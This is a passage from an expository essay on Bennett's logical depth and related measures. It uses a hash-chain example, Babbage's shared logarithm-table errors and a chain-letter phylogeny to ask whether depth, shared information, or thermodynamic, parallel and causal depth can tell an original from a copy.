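The same argument makes lucky accidents harder to dismiss. We can safely ignore the chance that the hash chain on a disk was a guess, but a closed system at equilibrium has so much time that even very unlikely fluctuations will occur. Bennett discusses "Boltzmann brains", fluctuations just large enough to produce a briefly working brain with memories of a past that didn't happen. He concludes that the inhabitants of any universe that will end in equilibrium have to assume, without support from observation, that they live unusually early in its history. They can't trust inferences from deep objects to long histories without this assumption.

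The real Earth, unlike one in a box, loses evidence by radiating it into space. Bennett (2013), in *Computation and Civilization*, shows a photograph of raindrop marks in the dried mud of a Las Vegas river bed in 1965. Rain washed them away a few days later. While such marks exist, reflected light carries copies of their position into space, but no one on Earth could catch up with that light. Bennett estimates that thermal radiation carries off about 10^30 bits per square metre per year, while newly formed rock can capture about 10^22, or one bit for every hundred million that leave. After the marks are gone, their position is still recorded in the universe, but not in any object we could examine.

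Depth itself does not vanish this easily. Soon after answering Albrecht, Bennett said that probably "not much depth is ever destroyed", because deep objects tend to contaminate their surroundings. He also argues that a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the long evolution behind it, so destroying most of the molecules in a forest need not destroy that evidence. Random noise leaves an object's depth much the same but lowers the significance level at which it holds. But the history of a particular thing is easily lost, such as where a raindrop fell or which of two identical bacteria divided first.

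### Short answers and compressed ones

A long calculation can also produce a shallow object, without any decay, if its output is short. Suppose a computer searched every possible game of chess and printed 1 if White can force a win and 0 if not. The search would be astronomically long, but anyone can print a 1 or a 0 at once.

By the definition of depth, any string noticeably shorter than the significance level is shallow, because a program can just print it. The number in the last block of the hash chain is only about 20 bits long, so on its own it is shallow at the 2,000-bit level, even though its maker could not have known what to search for without first completing the other 999 blocks. Bennett makes a similar point about the automaton's wake, where one can infer the whole history from a large enough piece but not from a small one.

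Compression can turn a deep object into a shallow one. The minimal program of a deep object x is incompressible, so a program that prints it verbatim runs fast and is about as short as any other program that produces it. The minimal program is therefore shallow, however deep x is.

Anyone who runs the hash chain's minimal program must repeat the search. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if a computer given it as input runs for a long time and then halts. Such an object determines the computation but is not evidence that anyone has carried it out. An agent that valued depth would therefore have to decide whether keeping the program was as good as keeping the chain.

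Finding an object's minimal program can also take longer than making the object did. Bennett calls an object "cryptic" if it is hard to compute a near-minimal program from it. Someone who has only the finished table or text may spend years looking for the short rule behind it, but the rule they eventually write down is still shallow.

Chaitin's Omega is the most extreme known case of compression hiding depth. It is the probability that the monkey at the two-key keyboard types a program that eventually halts, and it equals

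Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

The first n binary digits of Omega are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits halt. Bennett explains the method with a pair of scales. The left pan holds a weight equal to those n digits. All programs run in parallel, and whenever a program of k bits halts, a weight of 2^(−k) goes on the right pan.

Suppose that on some toy computer Omega begins 0.101 in binary, so it is at least 5/8 and less than 6/8. We run programs until 0 and 110 have halted, adding 1/2 and 1/8 for a total of 5/8. Any programs that halt later must together add less than 1/8. A program of three bits or fewer would add at least 1/8 by itself, so we know that no other program that short will ever halt.

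The first 30 digits of Omega settle every program of up to 30 bits in this way. These programs correspond to about the first billion entries of the halting sequence, which records which programs halt and is strongly deep. Omega, however, is shallow because its digits are random. *Relativized depth* (Bienvenu, Delle Rose and Merkle, 2021) uses the two sequences to illustrate how the same information can be organised differently. The first n entries of the halting sequence can be described in on the order of log n bits, whereas the first n digits of Omega need about n bits. Each sequence can be computed from the other, but no computable time limit is long enough to compute the halting sequence from Omega.

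This delay follows from the version of the slow growth law that Bienvenu and Porter prove. If a computation with such a limit could turn Omega into the halting sequence, Omega would also have to be deep. Neither sequence has a history in the ordinary sense, since no computer can generate either one, but they show that depth is a property of a particular encoding of information, not of the information itself.

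### Splitting and encryption

Bennett's method splits the hash chain into two random-looking strings using XOR, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. As a small example, let x be 11001001, the first eight binary digits of pi, and let r be the result of eight coin tosses.

| String | Bits |
| --- | --- |
| x (the original) | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 |
| r (coin tosses) | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
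| y = x XOR r | 1 0 1 0 0 1 0 1 |
| r XOR y | 1 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 |

The last row is x again. A string of eight bits is too short to be deep at any useful significance level, but the method is the same for 640,000 bits.

Someone who has only y can't tell what x was. If x had been 00000000, the tosses 10100101 would have produced the same y. For each of the 256 possible strings x, exactly one set of tosses produces this y, and all sets of tosses are equally likely, so y is no evidence for one x over another. This is the one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break if the tosses are random, secret and used only once. If x is long and deep, r and y are each almost certainly shallow, but the pair is deep.

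The randomness in this construction comes from outside, but Bienvenu and colleagues show that some deep infinite sequences don't need an outside source. They consider sequences of 0s and 1s whose nth entry differs from the output of the nth program on input n, if that program produces one. Every such sequence is deep, and every one is the XOR of two random sequences. A computation with a computable time limit can produce both random sequences from the deep one, so the pair contains no information that wasn't already there.

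Ordinary encryption is different because it uses a short key. Suppose a 1,000-bit program, including the key, can quickly decrypt an encrypted copy of the hash chain. By the slow growth law, a short, fast program can't add much depth, so most of the chain's depth must already be in the encrypted file. Ignoring small constants and the decryption time, the file's depth at 2,000 bits of significance is at least the chain's depth at 3,000 bits, or about 131 million hashes. The file is deep even though it may look like noise to anyone without the key. A compressed copy of the chain is also deep if a short program can quickly unpack it.

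This argument does not apply to the one-time pad, because its key is as long as the message. A program that turns y back into x has to contain all 640,000 bits of r, and a program that long could print the entire chain without using y. The ordinary encrypted file is therefore still deep, though its depth is hard to detect, while y alone is shallow. But for someone who already has r, y is as useful as the chain and as hard to produce from scratch.

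## Can relative depth tell a copy from its original?

Bennett's relative depth accounts for what someone already has, such as the coin tosses r, by giving the computer a second object as input alongside the program. It also seems like a way to detect copies, since producing a copy from the original takes almost no work.

### Depth with a free input

Bennett's 1988 definition of relative depth adds the free input, w, to his definition of ordinary depth:

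D_s(x|w) = the smallest T(p, w) among programs p that turn w into x and satisfy |p| − K(p|w) < s.

T(p, w) is the running time of p on a computer that can also read w, and K(p|w) is the length of the shortest program that produces p from w. If w is empty, relative depth is the same as ordinary depth.

The definition of relative depth needs K(p|w) rather than K(p). Suppose the filler in each block of a hash chain is a record of unpredictable payments, and w is the full list of payments. A program could read the payments from w and take the 1,000 winning numbers from a list of its own. Without w, that list looks like 20,000 random bits, so the program seems incompressible. But the payments and the rules together determine the numbers, so w makes the list redundant, and at a significance level of 2,000 bits the definition excludes the program. If the definition used K(p), it would allow the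 program, and the chain would count as shallow relative to the payments even though finding the numbers takes about a billion hashes.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, describe relative depth more loosely, as the time a string's minimal program takes to produce it from w. Taken literally, this would make w useless, because the hash chain's minimal program carries out the whole search even when given w. They presumably mean the shortest program that turns w into the string.

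For the earlier chain, with its fixed filler, relative depth at 2,000 bits of significance depends heavily on the input.

| Free input | Depth of the chain relative to it |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 262 million hashes |
| The first 500 blocks | 33 million hashes |
| The 1,000 winning numbers | About 1,000 hashes |
| A copy of the chain | No hashes, only the time to write it out |

With half the blocks supplied, a program can use its 2,000 bits on the other 500 numbers, and four bits per number makes each search 16 times shorter. A tiny program that outputs its input is enough when the whole chain is supplied.

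### One bacterium and a bottleful

Bennett used his flask of nutrient to argue that complexity doesn't add up the way weight does. The first bacterium adds a great deal of complexity, while its descendants add very little. He also pointed out that free energy, the capacity to do work, doesn't measure complexity, because the sterile nutrient has more free energy than the culture it turns into but seems less complex.

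He was talking about complexity as people ordinarily judge it, and had not yet introduced depth in that talk. Relative depth makes the remark more exact. In a rich broth, some bacteria divide about every 20 minutes, so one cell can become about a trillion after forty doublings, in a little over 13 hours. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years, on a whole planet, to produce the first bacteria. So the bacterium is very deep relative to the sterile broth, while the bottle full of bacteria is shallow by comparison relative to the broth and one bacterium.

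How shallow it is depends on the computer. A machine that does one thing at a time has to simulate the trillion cells in turn, whereas a parallel machine can simulate them all at once. Bennett raised this choice of machine when an audience member asked whether a beer-can pull-tab was as complex as the civilisation that made it. He answered that a machine that can simulate all of a civilisation's processes in parallel without slowing down needs no extra time to produce the civilisation's plausible by-products.

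The two halves of the hash chain show how the depth of a pair relates to the depth of its members. At a significance level of 1,000 bits, the first half has a depth of 131 million hashes, and the second half has the same depth relative to the first. The whole chain has a depth of 262 million hashes at 2,000 bits, so in this example both the running times and the significance levels add. If the second member is instead a copy of the first, it adds only the time needed to write it out, so the pair is barely deeper than one member.

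Bédard (2020), in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*, proves a more general relation, but in an unusual unit of time. The busy beaver function B(n) is the longest time for which any program of up to n bits runs before halting. It grows faster than any function that a computer can calculate. Bédard measures a running time by the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long and then halts. In these units,

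Depth(x, y) ≈ the larger of Depth(x) and Depth(y|x).

Depth here means the running time of the shortest program, with no allowance for longer ones. Bédard proves the relation for strings with a "sharp finish". Shorter programs for a string become available as the permitted running time grows, and in these strings the last reduction in program length exceeds a threshold that grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

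The relation involves a maximum instead of a sum because busy-beaver units are so coarse that doubling or even squaring a running time adds at most a constant number of them. This coarseness also makes the relation informative only about objects far deeper than any physical process could produce step by step. A very short program can count to a trillion, so the hash chain and its copy both have almost no depth in these units.

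Relative depth gives the expected answers in principle. A copy has almost no depth relative to the original, so the pair is as deep as the original alone. A deep string must be deep relative to any shallow string, which is the deterministic slow growth law again. A pair is at least as deep as either member, but two shallow strings can form a deep pair, as the coin tosses r and the scrambled string y do.

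### Why a comparison cannot show which came first

Suppose x is the original hash chain and y is an exact copy. Then x and y are the same string, so the depth of x relative to y equals the depth of y relative to x. The same applies to any other quantity calculated from the two strings, because exchanging identical inputs changes nothing. Low relative depth shows that someone who has one chain would save almost no work by getting the other, but it can't show which chain somebody made by searching.

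Relative depth can't distinguish a copy from an independent re-creation either. Even if two people each carried out the whole search without contact, their chains would be shallow relative to each other.

When two objects differ, their relative depths can differ too. The first 500 blocks are shallow relative to the whole chain, since a program can cut the chain in half, but the whole chain has a depth of 33 million hashes relative to the first 500 blocks. If we know that somebody made one from the other in a fraction of a second, we can conclude that they started with the whole chain. Without that knowledge we can't tell which came first, because the original searcher had the first 500 blocks long before the rest.

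An astronomical table may likewise be deep relative to the equations of motion from which it can be calculated, but people compiled tables of the planets' positions many centuries before anyone wrote those equations down.

### Measuring an object against what its maker had

It is better to measure each object's depth relative to what its maker had available than to compare the two objects with each other. The searcher who produced the original had the rules and the filler, while the copyist had a finished chain. By this measure the original is deep and the copy is shallow, although they are the same string.

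| How the chain came about | What its maker had available | Depth relative to that, at 2,000 bits | Hashes its maker computed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original search | The rules and the filler | 262 million hashes | 1.05 billion |
| Copy | A finished chain | None | None |
| Independent re-creation | The rules and the filler | 262 million hashes | 1.05 billion |
| Lucky accident, not counting the coins | The rules and the filler | 262 million hashes | About 1,000 |
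| Lucky accident, counting the coins | The rules, the filler and the tosses | About 1,000 hashes | About 1,000 |
| Search by someone with an unopened copy | A finished chain | None | 1.05 billion |

This is the best repair of relative depth, and it works in the cases that matter most in practice. It groups the re-creation with the original, which seems right if we want to credit people for the work they did. It also handles the lucky accident if we count the coin tosses as something the guesser had.

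But the strings in each row of the table are identical. All the differences come from the second column, which we had to fill in from knowledge of what happened. Courts face a similar problem in copyright disputes. They compare the two works, but they also ask whether the defendant had access to the earlier one, and they usually rely on letters, sales records and witnesses to answer that.

We also have to pick a moment and list what was available then. A minute before the original searcher finishes, the first 999 blocks are on the disk. Relative to those, the complete chain is shallow at 2,000 bits, because a program can simply print the last winning number. A novel would likewise be shallow relative to its last draft, which the novelist already has when making the fair copy. To credit the searcher with the whole search, we have to list what was available when it began, and the chain contains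 no sign of when that was.

In the last row of the table, someone has the chain in an unopened file but runs the whole search anyway. They have done all the work, but the result has no depth by this measure. Pierre Menard's case is similar, since he had read the book and, on his defenders' account, did not use it. We could count only what the maker used, but then we would need to know much more about the past. A sales ledger may show that somebody owned a book, but it is much harder to establish whether a particular sentence came from memory of it.

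### Shared information as evidence of copying

Depth is the wrong quantity for deciding whether two objects have a common source. Shared information, which counts the bits saved by describing two objects together, is better suited to this:

I(x : y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x, y).

If x and y are identical, describing y as well as x adds almost nothing, so their shared information is about K(x), regardless of how long either took to compute.

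We can calculate how unlikely a given amount of shared information is to arise by chance. Ignoring small corrections, the monkey at the two-key keyboard produces y with probability 2^(−K(y)). If the computer also has x as input, the probability rises to 2^(−K(y|x)), which is larger by a factor of 2^I(x : y). With x as input, the probabilities of all the strings that share at least k bits with x add up to at most 1. Without x, each of those probabilities is smaller by a factor of at least 2^k, so they add up to at most about 2^(−k). An independent process like the monkey's typing therefore has at most about one chance in a million of producing a string that shares 20 or more bits with x, and one in 10^30 of producing one that shares 100 or more.

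Unlike the monkey, two people who write in English about the same subject share a good deal even if they have never met. A fair test has to supply that common background as input and count only the information their texts share beyond it.

Two identical tables of the first million digits of pi show how shared information differs from depth. Each table is about 3.3 million bits long, but a program of a thousand bits or so can generate it, so the tables share at most about a thousand bits of information. Most of those bits describe how to compute pi, which any two mathematicians could know, and a million digits is an unremarkable place to stop. The matching digits are therefore hardly any evidence of copying, however long they took to compute.

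Genomes are at the other extreme, because they contain many arbitrary choices, which Bennett calls frozen accidents. His examples are non-coding DNA, and proteins that differ by several per cent between species while apparently doing the same job. He is reasonably certain that such choices take up at least several per cent of a genome's capacity. A human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so 2 per cent of it would be 120 million bits, in line with his estimate for the cells of one organism. Two cells could not have ended up with all the same choices independently.

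| Two identical objects | Depth of each | Information they share | Is the match evidence of a common source? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A million zeros | Shallow | Almost none | No |
| A million digits of pi | Possibly deep | About a thousand bits | Hardly any |
| The hash chain | Deep | Little beyond the rules and filler | Hardly any, if both makers knew the rules |
| A record of a million coin tosses | Shallow | A million bits | Overwhelming |
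| The genome in two cells of one body | Deep | At least a hundred million bits | Overwhelming |

Shared information doesn't indicate depth either. Bennett imagines a solution in which enzymes copy random DNA molecules, and which someone then stirs. Two spoonfuls of this soup would have less than twice the entropy of one, because many molecules in one spoonful have a copy in the other. He says an experimenter could in principle measure the difference as heat by carefully reversing the enzymes' action. But the soup is still shallow, because the process that made it is quick and trivial.

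In *Causal Inference Using the Algorithmic Markov Condition* (2010), Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf proposed a general rule for inferring causes from shared information. They started from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two kinds of event occur together more often than they would by chance, then one causes the other or some third thing causes both. Low air pressure, for example, causes both falling barometer readings and storms. Applying the principle requires many observations, because one falling reading and one storm could coincide by luck.

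Janzing and Schölkopf's version needs only one pair of objects. If x and y share substantially more information than unrelated objects would, then x influenced y, y influenced x, or something else influenced both. Bennett's two newspapers are an example of the last possibility.

Shared information is symmetric, so on its own it doesn't show which of these possibilities is true. Janzing and Schölkopf's rule has a second part that helps with imperfect copies. Given an object's direct causes, the object should share no further information with anything it did not influence. Suppose two people independently compute tables of logarithms. The correct values explain why the tables agree. Once those values are given, only each table's layout and mistakes remain, and the mistakes should have nothing in common. If both tables contain the same mistakes, they have some connection besides mathematics.

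### Six errors in the logarithms

In March 1827 the mathematician Charles Babbage described such a connection to the Astronomical Society of London in *Notice respecting some errors common to many tables of logarithms*. The Ordnance Survey was mapping Ireland and wanted 250 sets of logarithm tables for its surveyors. A comparison of thirteen tables published in London over two centuries with others from Paris, Avignon, Berlin, Leipzig, Gouda, Florence and China found the same six errors in almost every volume.

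In *Vlacq's tables in Chinese*, Roegel (2012) traces the six errors to a table that Ezechiel de Decker computed and Adriaan Vlacq published in Gouda in 1628. Babbage found all six in a Chinese table printed in Peking in 1721 or shortly before. Two of the errors are on neighbouring lines.

| Number | Logarithm in both tables | Correct logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 57628 | 4.7606335875 | 4.7606335475 |
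| 57629 | 4.7606410436 | 4.7606410836 |

The eighth decimal digit should be 4 in the first line and 8 in the second, but somebody evidently swapped them while writing or typesetting the page.

An arithmetical slip is a less convincing sign of copying than a misprint of this sort, because two people who use the same method can make the same slip. Vlacq's team, for instance, worked out most of the table to only twelve places, which left the tenth place unreliable, and anyone else who took the same shortcut might get some of the same final digits wrong. But poor rounding would not explain Babbage's six errors, because in each one a single digit in the seventh or eighth place is wrong and the digits after it are right.

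There are about 1.4 × 10^27 ways to choose six of the table's 100,000 entries, so specifying the positions of the errors takes about 90 bits. Specifying the wrong digits takes more. If errors fell at random, the positions alone would make an independent match extremely unlikely. Real errors may cluster in difficult places, which would make a match more likely than this estimate implies, but nothing about the number 57628 makes its logarithm especially hard to print.

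The Chinese table has many of Vlacq's other errors. Roegel compares the last two digits of the logarithms of 19 sines, taken at intervals of three minutes of arc. The Chinese digits match Vlacq's in all 19 cases, including the 12 where Vlacq's are wrong.

Roegel adds that Babbage may not have needed the errors to identify the source, because an earlier book of tables, Georg Vega's *Thesaurus*, already stated where the Chinese figures came from. The errors are still equally strong evidence, but the case was not a blind test of the method.

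### A family tree of chain letters

Bennett later tried the method on material that contained more mistakes. Between 1980 and 1995 he collected 33 versions of a chain letter that promised luck to people who passed it on and misfortune to those who didn't. Bennett, Li and Ma (2003), in *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories*, used shared information to work out how the versions were related. A typical letter was about 2,000 characters long, and the collection had 15 different titles and 25 names for the supposed author. Most copies were faded photocopies of typescripts, which suggested that people photocopied a letter until it became hard to read and then someone retyped it, adding new mistakes.

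They retyped all 33 letters in lower case, leaving out dates, marginal notes and line breaks. A standard method from genetics, which lines up matching passages in order, could not handle two letters whose sentences were in a different order. When they left those two out, the method wrongly grouped three short letters together, because short texts have fewer places in which to differ.

So they designed a measure of relatedness that does not depend on order or length. Information content is uncomputable, and they replaced it with the size of a file after compression by GenCompress, a program for compressing genomes. If C(x) is the compressed size of x, and C(x, y) is the size of both files compressed together, then

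relatedness = (C(x) + C(y) − C(x, y)) / C(x, y).

If two letters compress to 1,000 bytes each and to 1,250 bytes together, their relatedness is 750/1,250, or 60 per cent. Unrelated files score 0 and identical files score 100 per cent. The team calculated this for all 528 pairs of letters and used other software to turn the scores into a tree.

The tree was almost a perfect phylogeny, biologists' term for a tree in which all the letters that share a feature sit together on one branch. For example, letters with an added story about a woman's car also say that a man lost his wife 51 days after receiving the letter, where older versions say six days. Neither change occurs outside that branch. This is good evidence that the tree is roughly right, though nobody has a record of the letters' ancestry to check it against. Bennett, Li and Ma (1999) published the texts and the original versions in *Chain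 Letters Home Page*, so others can repeat the analysis.

The same measure can detect a common cause where there was no copying. It once flagged two students' programming assignments as unusually alike, although their instructor saw no sign of plagiarism. After being promised immunity, the students said they had discussed the problem and how to approach it but had not otherwise worked together. If they were telling the truth, the similarity came from their conversation.

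Compression programs can also miss shared information, because they look only for patterns they can find quickly. Bédard discusses an extreme theoretical case, called an antistochastic string. If one that is a million bits long and contains 600,000 bits of information is cut in half, each half looks completely random and contains about 500,000 bits, so the halves share about 400,000. But no program shorter than about a million bits can print the whole string in any realistic time, so no practical compressor would find the shared information. In a milder example, the coin tosses r and the scrambled string y share nearly all of their 640,000 bits, but a general-purpose compression program would find nothing in common between them.

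### When errors show direction

Shared errors show that two texts are related, but by themselves they don't show which came first. If Vlacq had copied the Chinese table, both would still contain the same six errors. We know he didn't because his table is dated 1628 and the Chinese one is about 90 years later.

The number of errors in each table is not enough alone to establish the order in which the tables were made. Henry Briggs's table of 1624 has a misprint in the logarithm of 80. Vlacq's table has the same misprint as well as new errors, and the Chinese table has both sets and some of its own. Repeated copying could have added these errors, but a careful editor who started with the worst table and corrected it in stages would produce the same tables in the opposite order. Anyone who can calculate logarithms could make those corrections.

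The chain letters pose the same problem. The relatedness scores give a tree without a root, so the team had to choose one, and they placed it near a letter with one of the earliest dates. To root their tree of 18 mammals, built with the same measure, they included a chicken, because biologists already knew that the ancestors of birds had split off before the mammals diverged from one another.

One of Bennett and colleagues' arguments about order depends on the root. The letters describe a man who receives $775,000 in some versions, $7,755,000 in others and $7,755 in the rest. A small slip turns $775,000 into $7,755,000, and another drops the last three zeros, while going directly from $775,000 to $7,755 takes a bigger change. They conclude that the sums appeared in the order $775,000, $7,755,000, $7,755, which supports their view that the title "With love all things are possible" is older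 than one that begins "Kiss someone you love". But the small slips show only that $7,755,000 belongs in the middle, because the sequence would be just as simple backwards. The root makes $775,000 the earliest sum.

Errors are better evidence of which version came first when a change is much easier to make in one direction than the other. Some letters mention a General Welch, others a Gen. Welch, and others a Gene Welch. A hurried typist could easily mistake "Gen." for a first name, but someone who had only seen "Gene Welch" would have little reason to make him a general. Judging the order this way requires some knowledge of how people copy, but it doesn't require a date on the letter.

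Information that a copyist could not have restored is stronger evidence still. If one manuscript lacks a page of arbitrary detail that another has, nobody could have produced the fuller version from the damaged one alone. But someone might have invented the detail and added it later. We can rule this out only if a third text has the same page and did not get it from the fuller manuscript.

Letter L28 is an unusual case in which such details reveal what a writer had available. Most of its text belongs to a late branch of the tree, where an officer receives $470,000 or $470. But in L28 he receives $70,000, and the letter mentions "Gen. Welch", a name that otherwise occurs only in versions from before that branch. Bennett and colleagues find it incredible that both old details reappeared by accident. They infer that whoever composed L28, or possibly a related letter, L21, had two different versions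 and combined them.

This works only because the versions differ, so it would not help with the second copies Bennett received of three of the letters, each within a few months of the first.

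## Do measures of the process itself do better?

When two chain letters match exactly, nothing in either shows which came first. Physicists and chemists have proposed several ways to measure the process that made an object instead of the finished object.

Three cases are useful for testing these measures: the original hash chain, which took 1.05 billion hashes to find; an exact copy of it; and a slow process with a simple output, such as a machine that runs for years and then prints a single 0. A measure of actual history should distinguish the original from the copy. It should also count the years the machine ran, even though the 0 is no evidence of them.

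### Thermodynamic depth

The physicists Seth Lloyd and Heinz Pagels proposed thermodynamic depth in 1988. Crutchfield and Shalizi (1998), in *Thermodynamic Depth of Causal States*, quote their view that complexity "must be a function of the process" that produced an object. According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), Lloyd and Pagels also started from the intuition that a complex system plus a copy of it is not much more complex than the system alone. In their example, evolution took billions of years to produce a bull, but one bull and a few cows can produce seven bulls fairly quickly.

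To define the measure, we divide everything a system could be doing into a set of macroscopic states, such as the readings of an instrument. A history is a sequence of these states. The thermodynamic depth of a state s is then

D(s) = − the sum of Pr(h | s) × log2 Pr(h | s) over all histories h that end in s,

where Pr(h | s) is the probability that the system followed history h, given that it is now in state s. (Physicists usually take natural logarithms and multiply by Boltzmann's constant, which only changes the units.) If eight equally likely histories lead to s, its depth is 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to pick out one of the eight. If only one history leads to s, its depth is zero.

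In the discussion printed with his 1994 chapter, Bennett said that thermodynamic depth "depends on the history rather than just the state". The old rock in his example has high thermodynamic depth because a lot of heat was given off during its history.

The formula averages over all the histories that could have led to s, so it doesn't single out the actual one. If the original chain and its copy are in the same macroscopic state, they have the same possible histories and therefore the same depth.

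We could instead score an object by its own history, using −log2 Pr(h | s) without averaging. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 owners downloaded the chain and one searched for it, and treat each method as a single history. The search then scores about 10 bits and a download about 0.001 bits. The original scores higher only because searches are rare. If 999 owners had searched and one had downloaded, the copy would score about 10 bits and an original about 0.001.

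The formula has the same trouble with slow processes. If a computer always starts from the same rules and tests the numbers in order, only one history can lead to the finished chain. That history has probability 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so a billion hashes add no depth. Another machine might toss a coin a billion times and then print a 0 regardless of the results. If the macroscopic states include the results of the tosses, about 2^1,000,000,000 equally likely histories lead to that 0, and its depth is a billion bits.

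### Which states should we count?

We could avoid this absurd result by choosing macroscopic states that ignore the coin, which would give the 0 no depth. Crutchfield and Shalizi's main objection to thermodynamic depth is that Lloyd and Pagels gave no rule for making such choices.

They show that the choice can give a state any depth from zero upwards. Putting everything into one macroscopic state leaves only one possible history, so the depth is zero. Treating one state as n equally likely states adds an amount proportional to log n to the depth, and we can make n as large as we like.

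Crutchfield and Shalizi's simplest example has three states, A, B and C. At each step, the next state is equally likely to be any of the three, including the current one. Each further step into the past adds log2 3, or about 1.6 bits, so a history of 1,000 steps gives a depth of nearly 1,600 bits. The process is completely random, yet its depth keeps growing, which contradicts Lloyd and Pagels's claim that such processes have zero depth. Crutchfield and Shalizi prove that, in general, depth grows at the entropy rate, a standard measure of how unpredictable a process is. They conclude that Lloyd and Pagels got the results they wanted in their examples by choosing suitable states.

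*A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) objects that if there are thousands of possible sets of macroscopic states, there are thousands of definitions of thermodynamic depth.

Crutchfield and Shalizi propose fixing this by putting two pasts in the same "causal state" if both give the same probabilities for everything that could happen next. In the example with A, B and C, the past makes no difference to the future, so there is only one causal state and the depth is zero. They prove that no other set of states predicts the future better, and that depth grows at least as fast with any other set that predicts equally well.

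This answers the charge of arbitrariness well, but it makes the measure worse at telling a copy from an original. Two identical files on identical disks will behave the same way from now on, so their pasts belong to the same causal state, however different those pasts were. The repair keeps only the part of the past that affects the future, and for exact duplicates, the difference between searching and copying may not affect the future. It could matter if people treat the original differently, for example by bidding more for it at an auction, but then the system has to include what they know about its past.

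### The energy a process uses

Reilly and Lloyd (2025) have since given thermodynamic depth a more physical reading in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*. They identify the depth of a process with its negentropy, the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of the maximum. Negentropy limits how many non-random bits are available to a computation. They also define "free physical complexity" as the free energy that a system uses over a whole computation.

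This last quantity, free energy, does depend on what actually happened. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor dissipates about 10^−16 joules per irreversible logical operation. Assuming 100,000 such operations per hash, searching for the original chain uses about a hundredth of a joule. Copying 640,000 bits at ten operations per bit uses less than a billionth of a joule. A careless searcher who tests every candidate a thousand times uses about ten joules. A machine that runs for years before printing a 0 also gets a large score, so free energy passes all three tests.

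Energy is still a poor measure of intellectual or computational work, because the amount used depends so much on the machine. By the same paper's figures, making or breaking a chemical bond in a living cell takes about 1.6 × 10^−19 joules, several hundred times less than a transistor's operation. A reversible computer, which never erases a bit, could in principle carry out the search while dissipating hardly any energy.

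Noise limits this saving. A computer has to correct its errors, and each correction pushes randomness into the surroundings. For t steps with a small error rate ε, Reilly and Lloyd put the total at roughly t × ε × log2(1/ε) bits. A trillion steps with one error per million would release about 20 million bits. A long computation on a noisy machine therefore can't avoid dissipation, but this dissipation is also a fact about the machine and its surroundings, and the finished chain does not contain it.

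Reilly and Lloyd's other two measures, physical time and physical memory, raise the problem of shortcuts again. The two are the least time and memory that any physical system would need to perform a given computation. Because they measure what a task requires, they would be the same for an efficient searcher and a careless one.

### Counting steps in parallel

Thermodynamic depth is based on entropy. In *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics*, the physicist Machta stays closer to Bennett and measures a system's history by the number of steps needed to simulate it. His main change is to let many processors work at once and count everything they do simultaneously as one step.

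Machta's reason is that a bigger system does not necessarily have a longer history. With one processor per molecule, a large sample of gas takes hardly more steps to simulate than a small one. He also considers a hurricane about as complex as a spiral galaxy, if we describe the galaxy only as a rotating mass and leave out its stars and planets. The galaxy takes hundreds of millions of years to form and the hurricane takes days, mainly because signals have farther to travel in the galaxy. His model of a computer therefore lets any processor reach any part of the memory in one step.

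Machta's measure applies to typical states of a system, not to individual strings. To apply it to the hash chain, suppose that every new chain gets its own random filler, so nobody can store the answers beforehand. For each block, 20 million processors can test 20 million numbers at the same time and will almost certainly find a winning one. The blocks must be searched in order because each contains the previous block's hash. By this measure, a search of a billion hashes therefore has a history of only about 1,000 rounds of hashing, plus a few steps per round to pick out the lowest winning number.

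Machta calls parallel depth a measure of history, but it does not follow the system's actual path. He uses the most efficient algorithm, which may take shortcuts "unrelated to the way these systems actually evolve". The measure does not count the century an equilibrium gas has sat in its container, or the years the machine runs before it prints a 0. A copy of the chain scores the same as the original, because Machta simulates both from a simple starting point. In a later paper, *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011), he describes parallel depth as closely related to logical depth but not to thermodynamic depth.

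### The longest chain of dependence

*Causal Depth as an Invariant of Irreducible Computation*, a preprint posted in July 2026 without peer review, defines depth separately for a process and for a state, a distinction that Machta's measure blurs.

A process consists of elementary events. One event depends on another if it uses the other's output. The causal depth of the process is the number of events in its longest chain of dependence. If a cook boils pasta and chops tomatoes before mixing them, the boiling and the mixing form a chain of two events. Chopping the tomatoes does not lengthen this chain, whether the cook does it before boiling the pasta or at the same time.

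Defining the causal depth of a state x requires two more choices: a starting state s0 and a class P of allowed processes. The causal depth of x is then the smallest causal depth of any process in P that turns s0 into x.

The relation between the two follows at once. The process that actually produced x is one of the processes in P, and the minimum of a set can't be larger than any of its members. So

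causal depth of the actual process ≥ causal depth of the state.

A process can have a much greater causal depth than the state it produces. Suppose a machine hashes a number, hashes the result, and so on a billion times. It then multiplies the last result by zero and prints the answer. Each step uses the output of the previous one, so the process has a causal depth of slightly more than a billion. But another machine could have printed the 0 immediately, so the state has a causal depth of 1. The preprint describes this gap between the steps that were unavoidable and the steps actually taken as "currently unmeasured".

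The motive for the distinction comes from relativity. Some writers have tried to identify logical depth with proper time, the time a clock records along its own path. Among the paths between two events, unaccelerated motion gives the longest proper time, which is why a twin who flies away and returns is younger than the one who stayed at home. Logical depth is the running time of the fastest acceptable program. The preprint objects that identifying the two equates a minimum with a maximum, and a property of an end state with a property of a path.

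When applied to actual processes, causal depth passes the test of a simple object produced by a slow route, but its results for the hash chain are less satisfactory.

| Process, starting from the rules and the filler | Hashes computed | Longest chain of dependent hashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original search | 1.05 billion | About 1,000 |
| Search that tests every candidate a thousand times | About a trillion | About 1,000 |
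| Lucky guess | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Original search, then copying | 1.05 billion | About 1,000 |
| A billion successive hashes, then a 0 | 1 billion | 1 billion |

Causal depth gives the searcher and the lucky guesser almost the same score. Testing one candidate does not require the result of testing another, so a million tests for the same block are only one hash deep, even if the searcher does them one after another. Causal depth measures the height of the network of events, while the searcher's extra tests add to its width. Counting the events would distinguish searching from guessing, but the count would also depend on how finely we divided the process into events.

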